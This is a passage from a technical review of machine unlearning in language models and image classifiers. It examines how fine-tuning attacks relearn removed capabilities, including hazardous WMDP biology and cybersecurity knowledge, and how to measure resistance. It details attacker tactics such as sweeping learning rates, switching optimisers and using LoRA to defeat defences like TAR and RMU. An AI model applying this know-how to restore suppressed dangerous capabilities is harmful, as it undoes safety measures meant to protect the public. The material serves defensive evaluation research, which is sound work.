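$$\rho_\tau = \frac{T_\tau(\theta')}{T_\tau(\theta_{\text{ref}})}$$

This ratio has no units, and it can be computed from examples or areas instead of steps. At $\rho = 1$, the edited model learns the capability no faster than a model that never had it. Ebbinghaus's savings equal $1-\rho$, with the reference model's training in place of his first attempt to learn the list. The ratio becomes unreliable when the reference model learns in one or two steps, because a one-step difference then changes it greatly.

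### Why a count needs a baseline

Deeb and Roger object that, without a reliable baseline, neither relearning time nor sample efficiency can show whether information was hidden or absent. Suppose an edited model returns to 60% accuracy after 30 steps. If a reference model never trained on the material needs 3,000 steps, most of the capability was probably still in the edited model's weights. If the reference also needs 30, the edited model may have learned the material afresh from the attacker's data, helped by its general knowledge.

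In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to restore a forgotten class in image classifiers by retraining only the final layer, without any real images. This worked against several unlearning methods. But a network that has never seen a class may still have features that distinguish it from other classes, so they applied the same procedure to reference networks retrained without the class. Only some of the unlearning methods showed more recovery than the reference networks. For the others, successful recovery was not evidence that the network had retained anything about the class.

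Edited language models usually relearn forgotten material faster than a reference model learns it for the first time. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark that runs many methods under the same conditions, scores relearning relative to a reference model trained only on the retain set. A score of 1 would mean that the edited models recovered no faster than the reference. The score was 0.48 when measured by how closely the generated text overlapped with the forgotten answers. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports 0.06 to 0.20 on similar overlap measures, because one epoch restored far more in the edited models than the reference learned in that time. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that handle images as well as text, training the edited model and the reference on identical examples with an identical schedule.

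Whether an edited model recovers more than a retrained reference can depend on the dataset. *UNO* (2025) trained edited image generators on twenty examples of what they had forgotten and compared them with a retrained reference after fifty updates. On handwritten digits, every edited generator produced the forgotten class less often than the reference, but on photographs of faces, every one recovered more. These were single runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but the direction was the same for every method on each dataset.

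A ratio above 1 does not prove resistance either, since a collapsed model also relearns slowly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, ran gradient ascent on Yi-6B, an open language model, for a hundred removal requests in a row, and then retrained it on the forget set:

| Learning rate during unlearning | Forget set: before, after unlearning, after retraining | Retain set: before, after unlearning, after retraining |
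|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% |

The second model resisted relearning only because it no longer worked. Xu and colleagues therefore call forgetting irreversible only when the lasting loss is limited to the forget set.

The main obstacle to using a reference model is the compute needed to train it, which for a large language model means a second pretraining run on filtered data. Lee and colleagues could train one for their Korean experiment because their models were small. It takes less compute to fine-tune an existing model on invented facts and then make it unlearn them, since the model before fine-tuning can serve as the reference. However, facts learned this way may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

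### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger found a way to manage without a reference model. To estimate the mutual information between weights and answer, which is zero if an edit has truly removed a fact, they collect facts that nobody could work out from one another and split them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. The developer unlearns both sets. The attacker receives the edited weights and the facts in $T$, and tries to recover the facts in $V$. With $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the developer wants to make this quantity as small as possible:

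$$\max_{\text{attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\left[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(\mathrm{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\right]$$

The attack is ordinary fine-tuning on $T$, which cannot teach the model the answers in $V$ because the facts in the two sets are independent. A model that does not know those answers should still score near chance on $V$ after the attack, so the experimenter knows the baseline in advance.

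They built four datasets of multiple-choice questions:

- **Years** asks when major events of the twentieth century happened.
- **MMLU**, a broad exam of academic subjects, provides categories that share little information with one another.
- **WMDP-Deduped** is the hazardous-knowledge benchmark without questions that test skills or rely on the same facts.
- **Random Birthdays** pairs invented names with random years of birth, which the model first has to learn by fine-tuning.

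Each split had 157 questions, and the attacker trained on four splits and tested on a fifth. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned to cost at most 5% of the accuracy on the retain set. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with exam questions, so an edit tied to one wording would not pass. Their result is a recovery rate:

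$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the edited model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

Retraining the original model as well corrects for any improvement that comes only from practising the question format. The earlier figure of at least 88% is this rate on the first three datasets, whose facts the model had learned in pretraining.

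Even a model that only guesses has a recovery rate above zero, because guessing scores 25% on average. If the original model scores 64%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 56%. That score restores about 80% of the original model's advantage over guessing, so correcting for guessing doesn't change the conclusion.

Stronger unlearning did little to prevent relearning. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, but retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates. The need to preserve other knowledge therefore did not explain why RMU had failed to remove the dates.

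For the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers both stayed below 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. They used only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to distrust claims of successful unlearning on benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts.

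They also built a model that certainly still contained the information. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays and keep the others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test can therefore detect facts that an edit has selectively hidden, at least in this artificial case.

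The split also deals with methods that merely slow training down. An edit might make the usual fine-tuning steps ineffective without removing any facts, which would raise the step count. Training longer on the forget set itself cannot show whether the facts were removed, because any model learns the answers with enough steps. If the facts are independent, the attacker can train on $T$ for as long as necessary and at any learning rate, because doing so does not reveal $V$.

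A low score on a relearning test is convincing only if the attacker has searched hard for good fine-tuning settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to obstruct fine-tuning. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much of the capability as they could get by fine-tuning the original model. They needed a wider search for RepNoise than for the other methods.

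The 88% figure reflects the methods of 2024 rather than a limit on unlearning, since newer methods do much better on the same kind of test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* split a filtered version of WMDP in this way and edited Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 64.0% on the biology questions before editing. Retraining raised the score of an RMU version from 26.7% to 49.8%, but raised that of the best version in the paper only from 22.8% to 26.4%.

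This test applies to fewer capabilities than relearning time does. It works for separate facts, but a skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others. For skills, researchers still have to measure how much training relearning takes and compare it with a reference.

### The same edits at five learning rates

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* shows how much a step count depends on the attacker's settings. The researchers took versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct edited by different methods and fine-tuned each to regain hazardous biology knowledge. They used AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimiser, at five learning rates with three random seeds each. The table gives the average number of steps until accuracy on the WMDP biology questions passed 60%, for some of these methods. ELM is another unlearning method,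 and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

| Model | Starting accuracy | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | over 510 | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
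| Gradient difference | 22.7% | over 510 | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, five of the six edited models look equally resistant. The TAR model had barely changed after 510 steps, at 30.7%, and a paper that tested only this setting could have reported almost complete success. At a rate ten times as high, the TAR model passed the threshold in about 66 steps and the RMU model in 30. The unedited model, which had nothing to recover from, also took 93 steps at the lowest rate and 20 at the higher one, so part of the apparent resistance came from the attacker's low learning rate.

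An attacker who has the weights can try all five rates and keep the best. The lowest number in each row is therefore the closest estimate of relearning resistance: 10 steps for the unedited model, 23 for RMU, 50 for gradient difference and 66 for TAR. TAR did add resistance, since its model took more than six times as many steps as the unedited one. But anyone able to fine-tune a model of this size can easily run 66 steps.

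An evaluation has to let the attacker tune training settings such as the learning rate, because a defence that withstands relearning at the one rate the evaluator chose may fail at another. Tuning takes little effort compared with building the defence, so a real attacker has good reason to do it.

The table measures how much training each edited model needs to relearn the capability, but not how much information each edit removed, because it includes no matched model that was never trained on the material. The paper also tests a separate model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. This model started at 40.8%, higher than any edited model in the table, but it needed about 126 steps to reach 60% at the highest learning rate and had not reached it after 510 steps at $10^{-5}$. The comparison is only suggestive because this is a different model with its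 own suitable learning rates.

### Other choices that change the verdict

The optimiser matters as much as the learning rate, and the two need tuning together. In a second set of runs, the ELM model passed 60% in about 26 steps with AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. With Muon, a newer optimiser, it had reached only 29% after 765 steps at the same rate. When Muon's rate was five times as high, the model reached the 60% threshold in 316 steps.

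Low-rank fine-tuning usually needs much higher learning rates than full fine-tuning. With LoRA on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the researchers needed 580 steps at a rate of $10^{-4}$ and 193 at $10^{-3}$. An evaluator who used the rates in the table above for LoRA would probably have seen little recovery. A model can also withstand one kind of training better than the other. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's own developers had shown it to be vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA.

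The choice of threshold can determine whether an attack counts as a success. RMU's result at the lowest rate is "over 510", but average accuracy was 55.8% at the end of the run, so the attack would have succeeded with a threshold of 55%. The actual threshold of 60% is also above the unedited model's starting accuracy of 48.2%, so the attacker had to exceed the original model's accuracy, not just restore it. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues on stories with a twist, the edited model would have a large head start with a threshold of 50%, but little or none with a threshold of 75%.

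A low starting score does not reliably indicate resistance to relearning. ELM began with the lowest accuracy in the table but recovered faster than any other edited model. Starting scores can still distort a comparison between otherwise similar models, because the model that starts lower must regain more accuracy to reach the same score.

The attacker's data determine which risk the test measures. Training on the forget set is usually the fastest attack, but it may also teach the model new material. Training on harmless or unrelated text tests whether ordinary users might restore the capability by accident. The format of the data also affects recovery. Deeb and Roger recovered the most when they trained on the whole exam question with its answer, and less when they trained on the answer letter alone.

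Random seeds can produce large differences too. The average of 223 steps for gradient difference at $5\times10^{-6}$ has a standard deviation of 248. These numbers are consistent with two runs that took about 80 steps each and a third that reached the limit of 510 without succeeding. In that case, the average is far from all three runs, and a higher limit would have raised it further.

### A minimal protocol

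*Erase or Hide?* (2025) contains most of a reasonable test. It retrains the edited model on 10% or 30% of the forget set at three learning rates, takes the highest score on the rest of the forget set at any point in training, and averages three repetitions. A separate test uses 1,000 harmless examples of instructions and answers. The evidence above suggests some additions:

1. Check the retain set first, and set aside any edited model that has lost much of its general ability. Deeb and Roger's limit of a 5% loss is a sensible default.
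2. Split the forget set into independent parts, then retrain on one and test on the other. For skills that do not split, retrain on the forget set and rely on the comparison with a reference model.
3. Put the original model and, if one exists, a never-trained reference model through the same attacks.
4. Try full and low-rank training, each over a range of learning rates wide enough that the best one is not at the edge. Repeat the test with harmless data.
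5. Use at least three seeds and report every run. Write "over 510" for a run that reaches the limit, and do not average it in as 510.
6. Publish the whole relearning curve, with the starting score and the retain score after the attack, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

Taking the best of many runs biases the score slightly upward. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and scored the model after each of six epochs, on test sets so small that scores were uncertain by up to about 5.5 points. The best of that many chance-level scores will be a few points above 25% by luck, which may largely explain why their control model, which had never seen the invented birthdays, scored above chance. Taking the best of equally many scores for the reference model cancels most of this effect.

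With five learning rates, three seeds and three models, each kind of attack takes 45 runs, most of them a few hundred steps long. Training the reference model takes far more compute than all of these runs together. When there isn't enough compute to train one, independent facts are the best substitute, because the score of a model without the information is known in advance.

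## Distance from the original weights

The quadratic derivation above predicts that, of two edits that raise the loss equally, the one that moves the weights farther takes more training to reverse. This suggests making a capability hard to relearn by suppressing it while moving the weights as far as possible from where they started. This method works fairly well in small image classifiers, but in language models distance is a poor predictor of how well a model resists relearning.

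### Forgotten images that come back

The best evidence for distance comes from *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026). The experiments used image classifiers because they are small enough to retrain without the forget set, which gives a reference model that was never trained on it. Most used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each.

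The forget set was 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes, ones that a network usually gets wrong unless it has trained on them. A network that had never seen the pictures still classified nearly all of them correctly when they were typical or randomly chosen, so an attack had almost nothing to restore.

The researchers edited the network with ten baseline methods, then fine-tuned each edited network on the retain set for ten epochs. In some runs they added 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures to the fine-tuning data. They always tested the network on forgotten pictures that had not been used in fine-tuning.

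Circuit breakers, random relabelling (training on random labels for the forget set) and SCRUB (which pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original ones) all lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50%, close to the reference model. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised that accuracy to nearly 100%, while the reference model stayed near 50% after the same fine-tuning. Since the fine-tuning used none of the forgotten pictures, the edited networks must have kept what they had learned from those pictures.

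Hinton and Plaut saw a similar effect in 1987, when retraining a network on some old associations revived others. Familiar data seems to matter in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments too. When they fine-tuned on test images, which the original network had never trained on, performance on the forgotten images recovered less completely.

The result also held for 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes. The reference model's accuracy on these started very low and stayed low, while many of the edited networks again returned to nearly 100%.

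### Two ways to measure how far a model has moved

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the edited weights that would predict which networks resist relearning. They tried linear mode connectivity and the Euclidean distance $\|\theta'-\theta\|$ between the edited and original weights.

Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. For models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ with about the same loss, *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the barrier between them:

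$$B = \max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

The models are connected if $B$ is close to zero. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that this usually requires shared early training, or reordering the neurons of one model to match the other. An edited model shares all of its earlier training with the original, so a light edit should leave the two connected. A barrier suggests that the edit has reorganised the network more thoroughly.

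Both measures roughly matched the relearning results. SCRUB moved the weights only a short distance and left no barrier between them and the original weights. The baselines that resisted relearning better had moved further, and a barrier separated them from the original. These included "catastrophic forgetting", which continues training on the retain set while weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. A barrier also separated the reference model from the original, even though both were trained from the same random initial weights.

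### Pushing the weights away on purpose

They then designed three methods around these measures:

- **Weight Distortion** adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. For 11 million weights, the noise alone is a move of about $0.02\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 66$.
- **Weight Dist Reg** trains on the retain set with an extra term in the loss that rewards distance from the original weights.
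- **Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT)** tries to build a barrier. It raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and the edited weights, while keeping the retain loss low at the edited weights themselves.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. CBFT created a larger barrier than any other method, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted relearning less than those two. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider distance a more reliable predictor of resistance than barrier size. CBFT did resist well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so the ranking depends partly on the data.

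Applying Weight Dist Reg or CBFT after another unlearning method also made most of the edited networks more resistant to relearning. TAR did not help, although it was designed for this purpose.

The networks that best withstood the attack had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. Resistance was also sensitive to the settings. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance when the researchers moved to ResNet-34, which is about twice as large, without retuning.

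Most of the unlearning runs also took about two and a half hours, compared with about three to train the original network, so a developer might as well retrain without the forget set. All the attacks used the same small learning rate. A better-tuned attack might have recovered more, although training for longer at that rate hardly affected the most resistant networks.

It is also unclear whether distance caused the resistance. Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg both disturb the whole network and repair it using only the retain set, so whatever served only the forgotten pictures decays. A large distance may just be a sign of this decay.

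### Why copying the right outputs is not enough

The experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that the starting point of training matters a great deal. In their bilingual experiment, described earlier, a model that had learned English and Korean came to match the outputs of an English-only reference model, yet still relearned Korean much faster. They trained it to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predictions differ:

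$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the reference model assigns to the next token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the probability that the student, the model being trained, assigns to it. The divergence is zero when $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are equal for every token.

The bilingual model had trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the reference model on only the English tokens. Matching the bilingual model to the reference used a full pass over English and Korean text at the same peak learning rate as pretraining, so it may well have moved the weights a long way.

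A second experiment used arithmetic and models with 300 million weights. The original model learned all four operations from equations and short word problems, mixed with English text. The target capability was multiplication and division, so the reference model was trained only on addition, subtraction and English text.

Lee and colleagues then trained each model on the target capability for 500 steps at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001. In both Korean and arithmetic, the matched model relearned faster than the reference model at every rate, while a student trained from random weights to copy the same outputs relearned at about the same speed as the reference.

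A likely reason is that the loss reaches its minimum once the outputs agree, so further training doesn't remove the mechanisms for Korean or multiplication that remain in the weights. The randomly initialized student never had those mechanisms, and it can learn very little Korean from an English-only model's predictions on Korean text.

A developer of a large model has no perfect reference to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They made these with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which pushes the model towards giving every token equal probability on the forget set. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Students trained from random weights to copy these models relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as the reference model.

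The teacher's quality limits the student's. In arithmetic, the weakest student came from the RMU teacher, which scored 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the MaxEnt teacher.

### UNDO: damage the weights, then repair them

Training a student from random weights takes about as much computing as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a partial version, which they call UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". It first suppresses the capability with an ordinary method, then damages a copy of the suppressed model, and finally trains the damaged copy to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. The damage follows this formula:

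$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to remove, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the copy is a fresh random network. With $\beta=0$, every weight shrinks by the same fraction, which moves the model a distance of $\alpha\|\theta_{\text{suppressed}}\|$.

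They fixed $\beta$ at 0.1, varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, and repaired each copy until it reached 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the retain set or had made one full pass through the pretraining data. More heavily damaged copies resisted relearning better and took longer to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, with a visible benefit at $\alpha=0.2$. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. The value of $\beta$ mattered much less.

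At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining took. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering needs a decision about every document. The 60 to 80% figure understates UNDO's compute because it counts training steps, and each repair step also has to run the teacher. It also excludes the compute used to train the original model.

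UNDO did less well on a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights. Lee and colleagues used $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise. UNDO slowed relearning of WMDP biology and cybersecurity under a range of attacks, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data. UNDO's advantage has therefore been clearly shown only on models with at most 300 million weights.

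*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* damages the network's weights in a related way, by repeatedly mixing them with freshly drawn random ones. After enough repetitions, its weights become statistically like those of an untrained network.

UNDO is consistent with the idea that distance from the original weights protects against relearning, because a larger $\alpha$ moves the copy further from its starting point. But a larger $\alpha$ also destroys more of what the model has learned. Separating the two effects requires edits that move the weights far but destroy little.

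### Moving far and keeping the capability

A developer could move the weights of many networks any distance from their original values without removing any capability. These networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If the developer multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes exactly the same function. Larger factors move the weights further. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged.

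*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses these symmetries to defend against privacy attacks. An attacker who has both the original and the edited weights can subtract one from the other to work out which records the company deleted. WARP hides this difference by moving the weights in ways that preserve the predictions. It reduced attackers' advantage by up to 64% when they saw only outputs and by up to 92% when they also had the weights.

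Distance from the original weights helps against an attacker who compares them with the edited weights, but a fine-tuning attack needs only the edited weights. WARP also chooses weight changes that shrink the gradients on the forget set. This might slow the first steps of relearning, but the benefit would come from the smaller gradients, not the distance.

Random noise can also move a model's weights a long way with little effect on its capabilities. *Distance Is Not Enough* added noise to most of the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model from Alibaba, and moved them about 404 from the original. Accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. An RMU edit with a length of only 26 lowered accuracy to 47.9%. Weight Distortion also begins with noise, but it then fine-tunes at length on the retain set, which probably explains much of the difference.

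The same paper tests distance as a predictor on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. It measures what the model still knows by extraction strength, which is near 1 if the model can complete an answer from almost nothing and near 0 if it needs nearly the whole answer first. The attack was one epoch of fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together. These are results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over three sizes of forget set:

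| Method | Distance moved | Extraction strength after unlearning | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.94 | 0.195 | 0.553 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.36 | 0.120 | 0.497 |
| RMU | 1.49 | 0.054 | 0.755 |
| NPO | 1.51 | 0.082 | 0.281 |
| Selective pruning | 191.9 | 0.187 | 0.443 |

RMU and NPO moved the model's weights almost equally far, but the RMU model recovered far more of the forgotten facts. Selective pruning, which switches off neurons that respond mainly to the forget set, moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as NPO, and the pruned model still ended with more of the forgotten facts than the NPO model.

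Across 30 edited models that still worked, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models that moved further always recovered less. Without the models edited by the paper's own method, the correlation was only −0.10. A score for how well an edit targets the weights that matter to the forget set and spares the others correlated much more strongly with recovery, at −0.78. This agrees with a finding in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) that forgetting survives fine-tuning if the edit hardly disturbs the retain set.

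All of these attacks used the same learning rate, so the exact correlations could change with better tuning. The noise result doesn't depend on an attack, though, since that model had never lost the capability.

### Distance to the nearest weights that can do the task

As noted earlier, an attacker can aim for any weights that perform the task, not just the original ones. The mathematics of gradient descent reflects this. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* quotes a standard bound on the number of steps $k$ needed to bring the gradient below a small value $\varepsilon$:

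$$k \ge \frac{L^2\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

$L$ is a cap on the curvature of the loss, $\theta_0$ is where the attack starts, and $\theta_*$ is where it ends. Doubling the distance between the two points quadruples the bound, but the original weights appear in it only as one possible end point. The bound is also only an upper limit on the number of steps needed, so raising it does not prove that an attack will be slower.

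The paper considers maximising this distance but judges it ineffective for foundation models, the large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. Pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks, so the distance starts small. The paper adds that gradient-ascent methods meant to increase the distance have not worked.

A model with only two weights shows how the two distances can differ. It multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and then by $b$, so its output is $abx$. The target capability is a slope of 1, and the loss is half the squared error in the slope, $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to

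$$a+\eta(1-ab)\,b \qquad\text{and}\qquad b+\eta(1-ab)\,a$$

The original model has $a=b=1$. Each edit below brings the slope to zero or almost zero, and the attack succeeds when the slope passes 0.9:

| Edited weights | Distance from the original | Distance to the nearest weights with slope 1 | Steps at $\eta=0.5$ | Steps at $\eta=0.11$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0,\ b=1$ | 1.0 | 0.82 | 3 | 13 |
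| $a=b=0.01$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 13 | over 50 |
| $a=0,\ b=3$ | 2.2 | 0.33 | overshoots | 1 |

When only $a$ is zero, $b$ still has its trained value, and the update for $a$ is proportional to $b$. At the higher learning rate, the slope goes from 0 to 0.50, 0.84 and 0.99 in three steps. When both weights are 0.01, each one's update is proportional to the other, so at first each grows by only about 50% per step, and after three steps the slope is still about 0.001. The distances from the original weights differ by 40%, but the attack takes more than four times as long when both weights are 0.01.

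With $a=0$ and $b=3$, the model is furthest from the original and quickest to restore, because raising $a$ to $1/3$ is enough. At the higher learning rate, the first step overshoots and takes the slope to 4.5, but a sensible attacker would lower the rate.

Even the distance to the nearest solution does not determine how long an attack takes. If both weights are exactly zero, the nearest solution is 1.41 away, barely farther than if both are 0.01, but plain gradient descent never changes them because both gradients are zero. An attacker who knew that both weights were 0.01 could restore the slope in one step with a learning rate of 100. In a large network, a rate that high would normally destroy the network's other capabilities.

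The edit to a single weight resembles common suppression methods, which disable one part of a computation but leave the trained parts around it, and those parts help to rebuild it. Shrinking both weights to 0.01 is the damage step of UNDO with $\alpha=0.99$ and $\beta=0$. This step also removes the surrounding trained parts, which may be why UNDO slows relearning.

Nobody can compute the distance to the nearest capable weights in a large model, but indirect evidence suggests that it is often short. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that a substantial share of random perturbations to the weights of a large, well-pretrained model make it better at some particular task. Selecting the best perturbed models and combining their answers by vote was competitive with standard post-training methods. Such improvements are extremely rare in small models, so findings about distance in small image classifiers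 may not carry over to large language models.

Very simple changes can also adapt a model to a task. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one vector per layer and added these vectors to the model's activations, using the same vectors for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 language models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA reached 74.5%. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the vectors contained about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

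Such a constant change seems to work better for things the model can already do. Gröger and colleagues took trained LoRA adapters and kept only the part of their effect that was the same for all inputs. This preserved 92% of the improvement for rules the models could already follow, such as repeating the last word of the input, but only 74% for arbitrary rules such as a made-up cipher. They tested ordinary models without unlearning edits, but if a suppressed capability behaves like the rules a model can already follow, an attacker may need only a very small change to restore it, however far the developer has moved the weights.

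### The line between an original and an unlearned language model

Cheng and Amiri (2026) give more direct evidence about edited language models in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*. They tested the model at points along a straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. The model often behaved much like the original for a large part of the line, and strong forgetting appeared only in certain stretches. On news articles and books, the model stopped reciting the text before it lost the knowledge in it.

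If models along much of the straight line between the original and edited weights still have the capability, then the nearest weights with the capability are closer to the edited model than the original weights are. In that case, the distance between the original and edited weights overstates how far an attacker must move the edited weights to restore the capability.

They also drew straight lines in weight space from unlearned models to models retrained without the forget set. Among the methods they compared, only NPO was smoothly connected to the retrained model on measures of forgetting. The others often had similar general ability but seemed to reach it in a different way. By contrast, *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a model unlearned with a small random part of the forget set is linearly connected to one unlearned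 with all of it.

A barrier can separate two models that compute the same function, so a barrier between an original and an edited model does not show that the edited one has lost the capability. In the two-weight model, $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ both give a slope of 1. Halfway between them, both weights are zero, so the slope is zero and the loss rises to 0.5.

Cheng and Amiri also found a way to increase resistance that probably has little to do with distance. They trained a curved path between two models unlearned with NPO, then averaged the weights of the two end points and three points between them. When fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, the averaged model kept its low score on WMDP cybersecurity much better than a model unlearned with NPO alone.

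The average of several models cannot be further from the original than the furthest of them. Cheng and Amiri attribute the gain to a smoother loss around the averaged weights. However, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text is a mild attack, and using the forget set instead would be a harder test.

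## Curvature of the loss and the speed of fine-tuning

Cheng and Amiri attribute their averaged model's resistance to a smoother loss. A smoother loss has less curvature, and researchers have tried to hinder fine-tuning by changing the curvature in two ways that look contradictory. Some flatten the loss around the edited weights so that small changes do not undo the edit, while others make the loss so steep that training stalls or wrecks the model.

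### How curvature limits the learning rate

The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights. Where the curvature is high, the slope changes a lot over a short distance, so a long step overshoots. High curvature therefore forces an attacker to use a low learning rate, so fine-tuning usually takes more steps.

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the loss that the attacker minimises, $\ell_*$ its lowest value, and $L$ a cap on its curvature. With a learning rate of $1/L$, each step of gradient descent satisfies

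$$\ell(\theta_{k+1}) \le \ell(\theta_k) - \frac{1}{2L}\,\|\nabla\ell(\theta_k)\|^2$$

The loss cannot fall by more than $\ell(\theta_0)-\ell_*$ in total. Adding up the steps shows that the length of the gradient must drop to $\varepsilon$ or below within

$$k = \frac{2L\,\big(\ell(\theta_0)-\ell_*\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps, so doubling the cap doubles the number. The bound with $L^2$ in the previous section follows from this one, because the starting gap is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2$.

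For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, an accelerated method due to the mathematician Yurii Nesterov comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss in about

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

steps. As *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* notes, no method that uses only gradients has a better guarantee, and even this one gets worse as $L$ rises. Like the earlier bound, both formulas give only an upper limit on the steps needed.

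The condition number compares the steepest curvature with the flattest:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values of the Hessian, which for a bowl-shaped loss are simply its highest and lowest curvatures. With a learning rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$, gradient descent satisfies

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_*\|^2 \le \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2$$

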